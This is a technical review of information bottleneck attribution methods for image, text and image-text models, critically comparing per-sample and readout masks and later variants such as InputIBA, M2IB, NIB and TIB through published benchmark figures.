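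Comparing heatmaps also has a more basic limit, because two similar heatmaps can summarise very different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes attribution as a distribution over paths that run back through the network, and measures how far this distribution shifts when the weights are randomised. It shifted a lot as soon as the first layer was randomised. Yet on a vision transformer, heatmaps from the same method had a rank correlation of 0.454 (ignoring the sign) with the originals after full randomisation.

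### How far the comparison isolates the way the mask is set

In the 2020 comparison, the two versions differed in several ways besides whether the mask was fitted or predicted, so the results do not isolate the effect of that choice. Most of the other differences probably favoured the per-sample version.

The readout bottleneck sat in an earlier layer than the per-sample one, which probably hurt it. In the broom example, the scores spread over the image as the bottleneck moved towards the input, and a heatmap like that would do badly on bounding boxes. The earlier layer also has a finer grid, which could help the readout version in principle, but the tile tests leave little room for this. An 8 × 8 tile covers one position of the per-sample grid and four of the readout grid, and the test adds those four scores together.

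Schulz and colleagues show per-sample heatmaps from several depths but score heatmaps from only one layer per classifier. Scoring the per-sample version at the same layer as the readout version would show how much of the gap between their scores comes from the choice of layer. This would take about two minutes for a thousand images at the speed Møller and colleagues measured for ResNet-50.

**Choice of β.** Schulz and colleagues report scores for the per-sample version at three values of β but for the readout version only at 10/k. They tried four values for the readout version, so 10/k may already be the best for degradation, though another value might have done better on boxes. Raising β from 10/k to 100/k lowers the per-sample version's degradation score on ResNet-50 from 0.572 to 0.534, just below the readout version's 0.536. A poorly chosen β could therefore produce a gap as large as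 the one between the versions. On boxes, the per-sample scores vary by at most 0.046 across the three values, so β is unlikely to explain the gaps of 0.136 and 0.156 between the versions.

Schulz and colleagues tuned both versions on the degradation score, and tuned the per-sample version much more finely. This gives both versions an advantage over the older methods in the degradation results, and gives the per-sample version an advantage over the readout version. Zhang and colleagues note that the choice of settings affects how correct an attribution method is. Schulz and colleagues do not state whether they tuned and scored on separate images. *Playing the Network Backward* uses a stricter procedure. It runs a grid search on 50 images for every method with adjustable settings, then compares the methods on 565 other images. Schulz and colleagues did not use the box test for tuning, so their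 result on that test is more convincing.

According to the text of the 2020 paper, both versions smooth the mask in the same way, but the paper's table of settings lists no smoothing for the readout version on ResNet-50. If the table is right, the readout masks for that network could contain more fine-grained noise, which would lower their scores. Any loss on the degradation test cannot have been large, since the readout version comes closer to the per-sample version on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16.

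Only the per-sample version receives the class to explain. Suppose a photograph shows a dog next to a bicycle, and the bounding box surrounds the dog. With the target "dog", the per-sample objective favours removing the bicycle from the mask. The readout network isn't given the target and may keep both. This favours the per-sample version on the bounding-box test and, to a lesser extent, on the degradation test. The advantage is real for users who want to explain a particular class, but it comes from the extra input, not from fitting the mask to each image.

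A correct heatmap scores badly on bounding boxes if the classifier relies on an object's surroundings, as with the boats and the water. This probably affects both versions, but the shape of the heatmap matters too. If a heatmap marks only a 5-pixel-wide outline just inside a box of 100 × 100 pixels, the outline supplies 1,900 of the 10,000 pixels that the metric counts. The other 8,100 have to come from areas that the heatmap scores low, which may be outside the box. This puts the readout version at a disadvantage if its heatmaps favour edges. Smooth heatmaps don't always score well either, since Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps reach only 0.465 on ResNet-50.

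*Playing the Network Backward* uses outlines of the objects instead of boxes, because scoring with boxes also rewards heatmaps for highlighting background inside the box. Even with outlines, a heatmap that matches the object better can be less faithful to the classifier. On a vision transformer, one configuration of the paper's method matched the outlines best, scoring 0.711 against 0.644 for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. But AttnLRP did better in a test that removed the most important pixels, scoring 6.43 against 7.48 (lower is better). The per-sample version's large lead on boxes is therefore poor evidence that its heatmaps are more faithful.

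An image with constant-coloured squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may react to the squares as well as to the missing content. This could favour either version. If a heatmap scatters its high values along edges, removing the most relevant tiles first also scatters the squares, which may disrupt the classifier sooner and so raise the heatmap's test score. Removing the least relevant tiles first leaves only scattered fragments of the object at the end, which lowers the score.

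The replacement value can also change which method wins. Møller and colleagues tested RISE, which averages many random masks weighted by the classifier's output, and Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt. In their main test, which deletes pixels by setting them to zero and inserts them into a blurred image, Integrated Gradients won by 0.332 to 0.253. RISE won when both parts used zeros, by 0.267 to 0.191, and when both used blurring. Schulz and colleagues used only one constant value, so it is unclear whether their smaller gaps would hold with another. Retraining the classifier on degraded images would avoid unnatural inputs, but they note that this takes a lot of computation.

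The box scores have little sampling error. Each image's score lies between 0 and 1, so with 11,849 images the standard error of an average cannot exceed 0.005. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because Schulz and colleagues report only one score for each readout network. Five runs of Ra-NEM, the trained explainer of Møller and colleagues, differed by up to 0.021 on a related measure, not much less than the readout version's deficit of about 0.036 on ResNet-50.

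The two versions differ in so many ways that the gap in the table cannot be used to estimate the amortisation gap, which may be only one of its causes. As published, the per-sample version did score better than the readout version. The difference on degradation for ResNet-50 is small enough that the layer, the tuning or an unlucky training run could explain it. The difference on boxes is much larger, and the most likely explanations other than amortisation are the layer and the target class.

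None of the four tests can show which version's bits are closer to the true amount of information, because multiplying a whole heatmap by ten would not change its result in any of them. Schinagl and colleagues point out that insertion and deletion curves depend only on the order of the scores, and the same is true of the box test.

### Later tests of the two versions

Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, tried both versions on Xception, a convolutional network they used to detect deepfake videos. After 10 epochs of training, the readout version's heatmaps "lacked consistency and clarity" compared with those of the per-sample version. They used the per-sample version for the rest of the paper.

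This agrees with the 2020 recommendation but adds little to it. They judged the heatmaps by eye and gave no scores for the readout version, and a clearer heatmap is not necessarily more faithful. Their training set was also tiny next to ImageNet, with 70% of 378 videos, or about 265. A readout network that has seen so few different faces may well produce inconsistent masks, so the test was probably biased against it.

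No later study appears to have scored the two versions against each other, so the 2020 paper provides the only measured evidence for preferring the per-sample version. That version's later popularity is not independent evidence, because Møller and colleagues chose it because it is recommended in the literature, and Huang and colleagues followed the original per-sample setup.

### The per-sample version in recent benchmarks

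Møller and colleagues (2026) ranked the per-sample version among nine methods by faithfulness, measured as the insertion area minus the deletion area. It came second on VGG-16, with 0.522 against 0.532 for RISE, and third on ResNet-50, behind Ra-NEM and RISE. On ConvNeXt it ranked below Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM++ (a successor to Grad-CAM) and both trained explainers.

The per-sample version has the second-highest overall average, 0.455, after Ra-NEM. However, this average covers three convolutional networks, while most of the others also include a vision transformer. On the same three networks, RISE's average increases from 0.422 to 0.451, so the per-sample version stays second by only 0.004. RISE takes far longer, at 9 to 17 seconds per image on these networks.

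The per-sample version does better on robustness, which measures how much a heatmap changes when a little noise is added to the image (lower is better). Its average over the three convolutional networks is 0.189, compared with 0.184 for Ra-NEM and 0.256 for Grad-CAM++. The other three gradient-based methods do far worse, averaging from 1.364 for Integrated Gradients to 1.494 for Saliency, a plain gradient map.

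Møller and colleagues suggest that the result on ConvNeXt is weak because smoothing favours heatmaps made of compact regions. Such heatmaps may suit VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but not networks that begin by cutting the image into patches, as ConvNeXt and vision transformers do. They do not test this explanation. If it is right, the 2020 comparison used the two kinds of network on which a smoothed mask works best, and its results may not carry over to newer classifiers.

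Other recent benchmarks leave the question open. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* compares its method with gradient- and path-based ones. *Playing the Network Backward* includes no information bottleneck method in its main comparison, which uses a vision transformer. Møller and colleagues left the per-sample version out of their transformer tests because they found no work that applied it to vision transformers. However, Huang and colleagues insert a per-sample bottleneck into the vision transformer that encodes images in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A comparison on transformer classifiers therefore looks feasible.

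## Classifier accuracy behind the mask, and label information in the mask

The tests above score finished heatmaps, but in an appendix Schulz and colleagues also report how well ResNet-50 classifies test images while the noise is in place. Without a mask, its top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which it ranks the correct class first) is 0.760. At β = 10/k, per-sample masks raise this to 0.984, while readout masks lower it to 0.660. The per-sample version has an advantage in this comparison because it receives the correct label as its target, and the readout network does not.

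### Accuracy and information loss

| β | Per-sample: information loss per feature | Per-sample: accuracy | Readout: information loss per feature | Readout: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mask | 2.500 | 0.760 | 2.500 | 0.760 |
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 1.000 | 1.822 | 0.761 |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 0.963 | 0.628 | 0.756 |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 1.000 | 0.222 | 0.735 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 0.984 | 0.079 | 0.660 |
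| 100/k | 0.019 | 0.427 | 0.023 | 0.302 |

The same β gives the two versions different trade-offs between accuracy and information. At β = 10/k, the readout masks let through about a fifth less information per feature than the per-image masks and reduce the classifier's accuracy much more. But the readout layer has twice as many features, so its masks let through about 60% more information in total.

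A lower β would not close the gap in accuracy. At β = 0.01/k, the readout masks let through more than 18 times as much information per feature as the per-sample masks do at 10/k, but accuracy only reaches 0.761. Small differences between the per-sample rows probably mean little, since accuracy dips to 0.963 at 0.1/k and is 1.000 on either side, and the appendix does not explain the dip.

The zero-bit guarantee holds only if the prediction stays the same when the noise is added. With the readout mask at 10/k, accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, so ResNet-50 misclassifies at least 13% of the images it normally gets right. For those images the guarantee does not hold, and a dark region may well contain something the classifier needs.

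The table gives no units. For the starting mask, the KL formula gives an average of 5.000 nats per feature, exactly twice the printed 2.500. Confusing nats with bits would not explain this, because 5 nats is 7.2 bits. According to its documentation, the IBA library calculates in nats and converts to bits for the heatmap, which doesn't explain a factor of two either. In *IBA paper code*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues explain how to rerun the bounding-box, degradation and Sensitivity-n tests but give no command for this table.

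If a calculation error halved every value in the table, doubling them would correct it. But if the error was taking the logarithm of the standard deviation instead of the variance, the value for the starting mask would be 2.497 and the other entries would be distorted by different factors. The entries are therefore good for rough comparisons with one another, but they can't be reliably converted to bits.

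### How a mask can raise accuracy

Letting through a feature that counts against the target raises both terms of the per-sample objective, L_CE and L_I, so minimising the objective favours replacing that feature with noise. The mask must also remove much that is neutral or redundant, because at 10/k the information loss per feature is roughly 96% lower than at the start. Schulz and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that the mask removes only negative evidence.

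ResNet-50 misclassifies 24% of the test images without a mask and 1.6% with per-sample masks at 10/k. The masks must therefore correct at least 93% of its errors. For more than one image in five, the heatmap explains an answer that the classifier did not give without the mask.

This could mean that the mask isolates real evidence for the label that other evidence had outweighed, or that it steers the classifier to an answer the image hardly supports. Suppose a photograph labelled "desk" shows a desk with a computer screen, and the classifier predicts "monitor". In a simplified version with only these two classes, the screen adds 4 to the logit for "monitor" and the desktop adds 3 to the logit for "desk", so the probability of "desk" is 0.27. Replacing the screen with noise that on average favours neither class raises that probability to 0.95. The heatmap is bright on the desktop, which does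 support "desk", but as with the wolf and the husky, it does not explain the error.

Now suppose that the desktop is dark and glossy. Some of its channels add 5 to "desk" and others add 5 to "monitor", so the desktop supports both classes equally. Masking only the screen would give "desk" a probability of 0.5. But the mask has a separate λ for every channel, so it can also remove the desktop's "monitor" channels, which raises the probability to 0.99. The label has then determined which half of the desktop's evidence reaches the later layers. The desktop is again bright in the heatmap, because the heatmap sums over the channels.

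The rise in accuracy depends little on finding a small set of relevant features, as the row for β = 0.01/k shows. The penalty there is only about 0.03 in the table's units, so the optimisation does almost nothing except raise the target's probability. On average, the final masks let through more information than the starting mask, yet the classifier gets every test image right.

The readout results suggest that the per-sample masks owe nearly all of their accuracy gain to the label. The readout network could have learned from the training set which features tend to mislead the classifier, and Schulz and colleagues write that for β ≤ 0.1/k it does suppress negative evidence and slightly improves accuracy. Their table shows an improvement only at 0.01/k, from 0.760 to 0.761, and a small loss at 0.1/k. The per-sample masks improve accuracy by 0.240. The readout network's limited capacity and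 earlier layer may explain some of this difference.

A fairer comparison would fit the per-sample masks to the class that the classifier predicts by itself, then count how often each version preserves that prediction, whether or not it is correct. This is also closer to ordinary use.

Suppression also makes dark regions ambiguous. The screen in the example is dark because it counts against "desk", while a blank wall behind it would be dark because it doesn't matter. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* addresses this for image-text models by identifying feature dimensions that work against the prediction, which it calls a negative property. In the per-sample bottleneck, one can distinguish the two cases by reopening a dark region and rerunning the classifier. If the target's probability falls, the region contained evidence against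 the target.

### Passing the label through the shape of the mask

In the desk example, the mask selects from real evidence, but a mask can also convey a label through its shape, with little help from the content it reveals. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies trained explainers that consist of a selector, which chooses the features to keep, and a predictor, which classifies the input from those features. L2X and a similar method, INVASE, train the two networks together. Because the selector receives the whole input, it can determine the class and encode it in its choice of features, and the predictor can learn to decode it.

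Jethani and colleagues show a version of L2X that keeps a single pixel of each MNIST digit and still reaches 96% accuracy. That pixel reveals almost nothing about the digit's shape and is useless as an explanation, but its position can encode the class, with one position for images of a 3 and another for images of a 7.

They also prove that joint training rewards this behaviour. The best selector keeps at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and every extra feature increases the penalty. When the class is uncertain, different combinations of features can represent different probabilities. A bottleneck layer with hundreds of thousands of features would have more than enough to encode the 1,000 ImageNet classes this way.

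Joint training can also produce explanations that omit features whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. An abnormal troponin level, a sign of heart injury, makes cardiac imaging the relevant evidence, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more informative. The selector can use the troponin level to choose between the two and then leave it out of the explanation, even though it mattered for every patient.

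### What changes when the classifier is frozen

These proofs require a predictor that adapts to the selector. In information bottleneck attribution, the later layers of the classifier are frozen, so they cannot learn that a certain position or channel stands for "desk". Freezing them also makes the troponin problem less severe, because masking a feature they need to interpret the others will usually harm the prediction. The mask can still drop such a feature when the remaining features happen to be unambiguous.

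The noise layer also leaves few traces of the mask's shape. If we keep the mask but replace the image's features with independent noise with the same mean and variance, the bottleneck output has its usual mean everywhere, and only its variance depends on the mask value λ. Later layers may react to a change in variance, but this is a much weaker signal than the position of a lone visible pixel.

Freezing the classifier does not prevent a mask from steering it, however. Suppose 400,000 features each shift the logit of some class by 0.001, up or down at random. Their effects mostly cancel, so together they typically shift it by about 0.6. A mask that keeps only the features with upward effects shifts it by 200, and a mask could do this for any class. The blur reduces this freedom because neighbouring positions in a channel can no longer have unrelated values, but it does not restrict the choice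 between channels. If every block of 3 × 3 positions in a channel had to share one value, the shift would be about 55.

Real features do not behave like random, independent votes, and the accuracies at high β suggest that steering is harder than this calculation implies. Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only about 7 nats. At 100/k, the per-sample masks let through a total of about 7,600 in the table's units, but the classifier is right on only 43% of the images. L_I may overestimate the true information many times over, but this total is about a thousand times what a label needs. If the masks could convey the label efficiently without the image's content, accuracy should not fall this low.

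A similar argument applies to the readout version. The readout network receives the final class scores, which already contain the classifier's original answer. If it had learned to send that answer through the mask, accuracy would stay near 0.760 as β rises, but it falls to 0.660 and then to 0.302. The mask therefore doesn't reliably encode the answer, though the class scores may still influence it. Because the scores and the weights of the 1×1 convolutions are the same at every position, the scores by themselves can only favour certain channels across the whole image, and this preference would not be visible in the heatmap.

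If the mask encoded the label, L_I would still include that information, because it rises with any dependence of the bottleneck output on the image or the label. But the heatmap would highlight the locations that encode the label, even if the evidence for it is elsewhere in the image.

### Experiments that would detect it

The most direct test of the per-sample version is to fit masks to wrong labels. For each image, one would run the optimisation with the true label, the classifier's own prediction and a random other class, and record how often the classifier predicts the target and how much information the mask lets through. If random classes succeed as often as true ones with a similar amount of information, an accuracy of 0.984 does not measure evidence in the image. If they usually fail or need far more information, the image does support the true labels. At the speed that Møller and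 colleagues measured for ResNet-50, fitting the two additional targets for 1,000 images would take about four minutes.

One can test whether a mask selects particular channels by opening all channels in the bright region and closing all channels elsewhere. In the glossy desktop example, this would lower the probability of "desk" from 0.99 to 0.5. One can test whether the shape of a mask carries the label by applying the mask from one image to the features of an image from another class. If the classifier then tends to give the first image's label, the label came from the mask.

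Training a decoder to predict the label from the mask alone would be less conclusive, because even a mask that follows the evidence perfectly may have the outline of a zebra and so reveal the label.

For the readout version, one could replace the class scores with those of another image and leave the feature maps unchanged. If the masked classifier's predictions then shift towards the other image's class, the scores influence the mask in a way that affects the prediction. This should need no new training, because the published code includes model weights and a readout notebook. However, the readout network was not trained on such mismatched inputs, so one should first check that they don't just produce bad masks.

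Retraining the classifier on masked images, as in the ROAR test, would be less reliable. Jethani and colleagues point out that a retrained classifier can learn to use information encoded in the masks. This risk is particularly high for the per-sample version when its masks are computed using the true labels, because the pattern of missing regions may then reveal the label. ROAR could favour the per-sample version for that reason alone.

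Jethani and colleagues instead propose EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator on inputs with each feature removed at random with probability one half. These masks are independent of the input, so the evaluator cannot learn to infer the class from which features are missing. EVAL-X then measures how well the evaluator predicts the class from the features the explainer selects.

For the bottleneck, one could train a copy of the later layers in the same way, using the original classifier's predictions as targets so that the copy still represents that classifier. The random masks would have to be smooth and vary in size, because fitted masks keep compact regions, which masking each position independently at random almost never produces.

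A drop in accuracy on the evaluator would not prove that the masks contain a code. Replacing features with independent noise tests how the classifier behaves when those features carry no signal. The evaluator estimates the answer from the visible features, including what they imply about the missing ones. Sarpong and Commey note that these two ways of treating missing features agree only when the features are independent, which they are not in a convolutional layer. One would therefore need to measure the gap between the evaluator and the frozen classifier on random masks first, then check whether it is larger on the fitted ones.

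Even then, EVAL-X would not detect the steering in the example of the glossy desktop. The evaluator was trained on random masks, so it treats the absence of the "monitor" channels as random. It would predict "desk" with confidence for the same reason as the frozen classifier. Only the test with wrong labels would show that the desktop could have supported "monitor" equally well.

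## How later methods for text, video and image-text models set the mask

Schulz and colleagues designed the noise layer for convolutional classifiers, where each position in a feature map matches a region of the image and the target is one of a fixed list of classes. Many later models don't meet one or both of these conditions, so the methods built for them change where the noise is added, what the mask has to preserve, or how strong the noise is.

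### Text: when positions stop matching words

The first successor, *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020), explains BERT, a language model that splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a vector. Every layer mixes information between the vectors, so the vector for "good" can also reflect the "not" in front of it. The method keeps the noise layer, the Gaussian reference and the objective, and fits a new mask to every text. It places the bottleneck after layer 9 of 12 and scores each token by adding up the bits of all features in its vector.

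To test the scores, they removed the highest-scoring 11% of tokens and measured how far the probability of the target class fell. They compared the bottleneck with Integrated Gradients and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's output on altered copies of the text. The datasets were IMDB (film reviews), MNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), and AG News (news topics).

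| Drop in probability | IMDB | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched | AG News | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 0.229 | 0.374 | 0.367 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.226 | 0.233 | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| LIME | 0.038 | 0.244 | 0.260 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

The bottleneck beats the other methods clearly on IMDB and MNLI and narrowly on RTE, but loses on AG News. No method has much effect on AG News, probably because a news story contains many words that reveal its topic. The IMDB result may be partly due to the choice of layer. When Jiang and colleagues tried different layers on 1,000 IMDB test reviews, layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the best scores.

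A score for a position in a hidden layer explains a word only if the vector at that position still mainly represents that word. This is doubtful in an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward, so each position also summarises the words before it. Zhang and colleagues put the original bottleneck in a hidden layer of a four-layer LSTM trained on IMDB movie reviews and treated the scores as word scores. In the review they print, nearly every word gets a high score, including "and" and "the".

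The same noise layer does well on IMDB reviews with BERT but fails with an LSTM. One possible reason, which neither paper tests, is that BERT's skip connections carry each token's own vector forward through the layers, so each position keeps more of its original meaning.

### InputIBA: moving the mask to the input

Zhang and colleagues avoid the mismatch by masking the input itself, which can be pixels or word vectors. The difficulty is that the usual Gaussian reference overestimates information most at the input. Their method, InputIBA, therefore builds a different reference for each image in three rounds of fitting:

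1. Fit an ordinary per-sample mask in a deep layer. For VGG-16, this is conv4_1, with the usual ten steps.
2. Fit a mask λ_G to the pixels so that the noisy image produces deep features like those that the first mask lets through. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two sets of features apart, and λ_G changes until they are hard to distinguish. The mean and spread of the noise are also learned. This round takes 20 epochs.
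3. Fit the final pixel mask, Λ, in 60 steps. It has to preserve the prediction, and λ_G determines how heavily the objective penalises each pixel.

The penalty for one pixel, with r for its distance from the usual mean in standard deviations, is

KL = ln[ (1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ) ] + [ (1 − Λ)² + r²Λ²(1 − λ_G)² ] / [ 2(1 − λ_GΛ)² ] − 1/2

If λ_G is 0, this is the original formula. For a pixel with r = 1 and Λ = 0.5, the penalty is then 0.64 bits. It falls to 0.26 bits at λ_G = 0.5 and to zero at λ_G = 1. The final mask can thus keep pixels that matter to the deep features with little or no penalty, while the full penalty applies to all others.

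This solves the problem of the disappearing broom, but it changes what the penalty measures. In the original method, the reference distribution is the same for all images and contains no information about the image being explained. In InputIBA, the reference already contains the pixels that λ_G lets through. A pixel can therefore pass intact with a penalty of zero bits, so a zero penalty no longer means that the network does not need that pixel. The values in the output mask Λ are better read as a ranking of pixels than as amounts of information.

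Zhang and colleagues propose a box-based measure called the effective heat ratio, on which InputIBA scores 0.476 and the original method scores 0.356. For a range of thresholds, the measure divides the attribution inside the object's box by the number of pixels above the threshold, then averages the ratios. Sharp heatmaps with little spread outside the box score well. Guided backpropagation scores 0.421, although its heatmaps barely change when the classifier's weights are randomised, so a high score is weak evidence that a heatmap explains the classifier.

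The other tests relate more directly to the classifier. InputIBA did best on insertion and deletion for ImageNet, and on Sensitivity-n when more than about 100 pixels were removed. In a test on CIFAR-10 that retrains the classifier after removing pixels, Grad-CAM and another mask-fitting method did slightly better than both bottleneck methods. Smoothing the InputIBA heatmaps closed this gap.

Zhang and colleagues' method takes 24 seconds to produce a heatmap for VGG-16 on an RTX 3090 graphics card. That is very roughly 70 times as long as Møller and colleagues measured for the original method on a newer card. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slower and add that its complexity may discourage people from using it.

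### M2IB: a caption in place of a class

CLIP matches images with text instead of choosing from a list of classes. Its image and text encoders each turn their input into a vector, called an embedding, and the two embeddings should point in similar directions if a caption fits a picture. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* introduces M2IB, which adapts the bottleneck to such models. To explain the image, M2IB fits a mask in the image encoder that keeps the image's embedding close to the caption's. To explain the caption, it fits a mask in the text encoder that keeps the caption's embedding close to the image's.

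The objective for the image is to maximise

cos(e_text, g(Z)) − β · KL[ P(Z|image) ‖ N(0, 1) ]

where e_text is the caption's embedding and g(Z) is the embedding that the rest of the image encoder computes from the noisy features. The cosine comes from the same kind of lower bound as the classification loss. M2IB models the caption's embedding as a Gaussian centred on g(Z), so the logarithm of its probability falls with the squared distance between the two. For vectors of length 1, that squared distance is 2 − 2cos, and maximising the probability is the same as maximising the cosine.

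M2IB can take any phrase as its target, and the highlighted part of the image changes with the phrase. This is more useful than not needing ground-truth labels, which the M2IB paper presents as an advantage over methods for classifiers. The original method doesn't strictly need those labels either, since it can explain the predicted class.

However, the cosine compares the image with only one caption. A classifier's cross-entropy also depends on the competing classes, so masking out evidence for "cat" can lower the loss when the target is "dog". M2IB's objective contains no competing caption, which could explain why, in an example from *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, it still highlights a cat's face when the text is about a dog.

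M2IB fits its masks with the original per-sample settings. According to the M2IB paper, this takes 100 forward passes and 1.2 seconds per image-text pair, while RISE takes about 2,300 passes and 7.8 seconds.

M2IB's heatmaps have an average overlap (IoU) of 22.6% with the boxes marking findings on chest X-rays, slightly more than an attention-based method (21.7%) and a plain gradient map (21.6%). Its lead is much larger in a test that retrains the model on X-rays without their highest-scored pixels. This raises the loss on intact X-rays by 38.7% for M2IB, compared with 25.5% for the gradient map. But M2IB's layer, β and noise strength were chosen with this same test, on separate images, which gives it an advantage. On captions, RISE and another perturbation method beat M2IB on some measures, because a short text has so few possible masks that these methods can try a large share of them.

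The heatmaps sometimes cover only part of the relevant object, such as a piece of a bridge. The M2IB paper suggests the model may use only a few patterns in the image. The objective also favours dropping redundant evidence, as with the two zebras, and lowering β enlarges the highlighted area.

### NIB: removing the noise and β

The NIB paper objects that M2IB's heatmaps depend on random noise and on β. Its own method, NIB, replaces the fitted mask with a single λ for the whole layer. It moves λ from 0 to 1 in ten steps and records how the similarity between image and text responds to each feature along the way. The score of position i is

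A_i = sum over channels c of z_ic · (average over λ of ∂S/∂z̃_ic)

Here z_ic is the original feature, z̃_ic = λz_ic is the scaled feature, and S is the similarity. With small enough steps, the scores add up to the difference in similarity between the full features and features of zero. Negative scores mark evidence against the text.

NIB's justification starts with a noisy signal, λz + ε, whose information about the input rises with λ. NIB then shrinks the variance of the noise, σ², to zero to remove the randomness. But its bound on the information, the average of λ²‖z‖²/(2σ²), grows without limit as σ² shrinks. Without noise, anyone who knows λ can divide λz by it and recover the features exactly, so the bottleneck removes no information unless λ is 0. The resulting formula is that of Integrated Gradients, applied to a hidden layer with zero as the starting point. It may still be a good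 attribution method, but the information bottleneck no longer explains why it should work.

The reported comparison with M2IB depends heavily on β. The table shows the confidence drop, the fall in similarity when only the highlighted part of the image or text is kept. A smaller drop is better.

| | NIB | M2IB, β = 0.1 | M2IB, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, image | 0.944 | 1.124 | 0.874 |
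| ImageNet, image | 0.901 | 1.203 | 0.835 |
| Flickr8k, image | 1.450 | 1.473 | 1.254 |
| Conceptual Captions, text | 0.271 | 1.706 | 0.978 |
| ImageNet, text | 0.419 | 2.539 | 1.190 |
| Flickr8k, text | 0.456 | 2.078 | 1.179 |

NIB scores better than M2IB on all six rows at β = 0.1, the value that tuning M2IB gave for captioned photographs. At β = 0.01, M2IB is ahead on all three image rows, while NIB is still far ahead on text. The image results call for caution because this measure belongs to the same family as Average Drop, which gives better scores to heatmaps that mark everything as important, and a lower β lets more of the image through.

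These figures support the complaint that the choice of β matters, but NIB also has settings that affect its results. Moving it from layer 9 to layer 3 raises the text drop on ImageNet from 0.42 to 2.37 and lowers the image drop from 0.90 to 0.69, so no single layer is best for both.

NIB processes 1.6 to 2.4 pairs per second and M2IB processes 0.7 to 0.8, so NIB takes about 64% less time per pair on average. The NIB paper also counts 12 forward and 10 backward passes for NIB, and 22 forward and 20 backward passes for M2IB. These counts appear to treat all ten noisy copies as one pass. Ten steps in each of two encoders would account for M2IB's 20 backward passes, but NIB's 10 would cover only one encoder, so the measured speeds are a better guide.

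### TIB: noise that depends on the image-text pair

Captions collected from the web often describe their pictures badly, and M2IB can produce forced explanations for such pairs. To reduce them, TIB, the method of Huang and colleagues, adds a small branch that reads the features at the bottleneck and predicts one noise scale, σ(x), for the whole input:

Z = λR + σ(x)(1 − λ)ε

The scale also sets the weight of the similarity term in the objective, which is (σ²)^(α − 1), where α is a setting between 0 and 1. The weight of the information penalty stays at β. If σ² is 4, the similarity counts a quarter as much as it would at σ² = 1 when α = 0, and half as much when α = 0.5. A pair that seems unreliable has a large σ², so in effect it gets a higher β and its mask closes further. This may be why TIB is less sensitive to the user's choice of β. A separate term in log σ² keeps the branch from giving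 every pair a large σ².

TIB fits the mask to each sample, but the implementation details don't make clear whether the branch is also fitted separately to each pair. One experiment suggests that it is. Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite captions to be vaguer but still correct. With more optimisation steps, the predicted variance fell for these pairs but stayed high for pairs with wrong captions. If the branch instead learned from many pairs, TIB would be partly amortised, with a trained noise scale and a mask fitted to each sample.

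One test used photographs of known objects from the RefCOCO dataset, each paired with one accurate caption and two kinds of faulty caption. The score was the overlap (IoU) between the heatmap and the correct object, averaged over five random seeds.

| Caption | TIB | M2IB | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 16.26% | 14.20% | 11.96% |
| Faulty, "selective bias" | 14.21% | 11.76% | 9.72% |
| Faulty, "perturbation bias" | 11.83% | 8.73% | 7.08% |

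TIB has the highest overlap for every kind of caption, and its lead over M2IB grows from 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points as the captions get worse. The standard deviation over the seeds is about 1 point for TIB and 2 for M2IB. With five seeds each, the difference is a little under two standard errors on accurate captions and about three on the worst captions. The overlaps are low for all three methods.

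An ablation gives some evidence that the predicted noise scale is useful. The measure is the share of cases in which the similarity rises when only the highlighted region is kept. Replacing the learned scale with a fixed one lowers that share by about 4 percentage points. Reversing the learned scale, so that unreliable pairs get the least noise, lowers it by 3.4 points for accurate captions and by more than 8 points for faulty ones.

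Whether M2IB or NIB does better depends on the test. NIB does worse than M2IB on overlap here, although it does better in most comparisons in its own paper. Their ranking can differ between papers even on the same measure. On text from Conceptual Captions, NIB's own paper reports a confidence drop of 0.27 for NIB and 1.71 for M2IB, while Huang and colleagues report 1.13 and 0.90. The two papers use different samples and thresholds, which evidently affect the results more than the choice of method does.

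Huang and colleagues concede that noise whose strength depends on the input may leak information about that input. They discuss this for a version of TIB without β, where NIB's theoretical guarantees no longer strictly hold, and argue that the guarantees hold approximately if the leak is small. The same problem affects the ordinary version. With the mask fully closed, the later layers receive σ(x)ε, and the spread of these values reveals σ(x). CLIP's image encoder has 50 vectors of 768 numbers in each layer, enough to estimate σ(x) to within about 0.4%. The later layers can therefore still detect how reliable the pair seemed, even when they receive only noise. But σ(x) is a single number for the whole image, so the leak doesn't reveal where an object is. It weakens the guarantee for closed masks more than it weakens the ranking of regions.

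### CoIBA: one mask for several layers

In a vision transformer, the heatmap can depend on which layer the mask is fitted to. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, fitted the original bottleneck to one layer at a time and got different heatmaps for the same prediction. For one photograph, the mask in an early layer highlighted a barrel, and masks in deeper layers highlighted the top or the bottom of the wheels. No layer consistently gave the best insertion and deletion scores across images.

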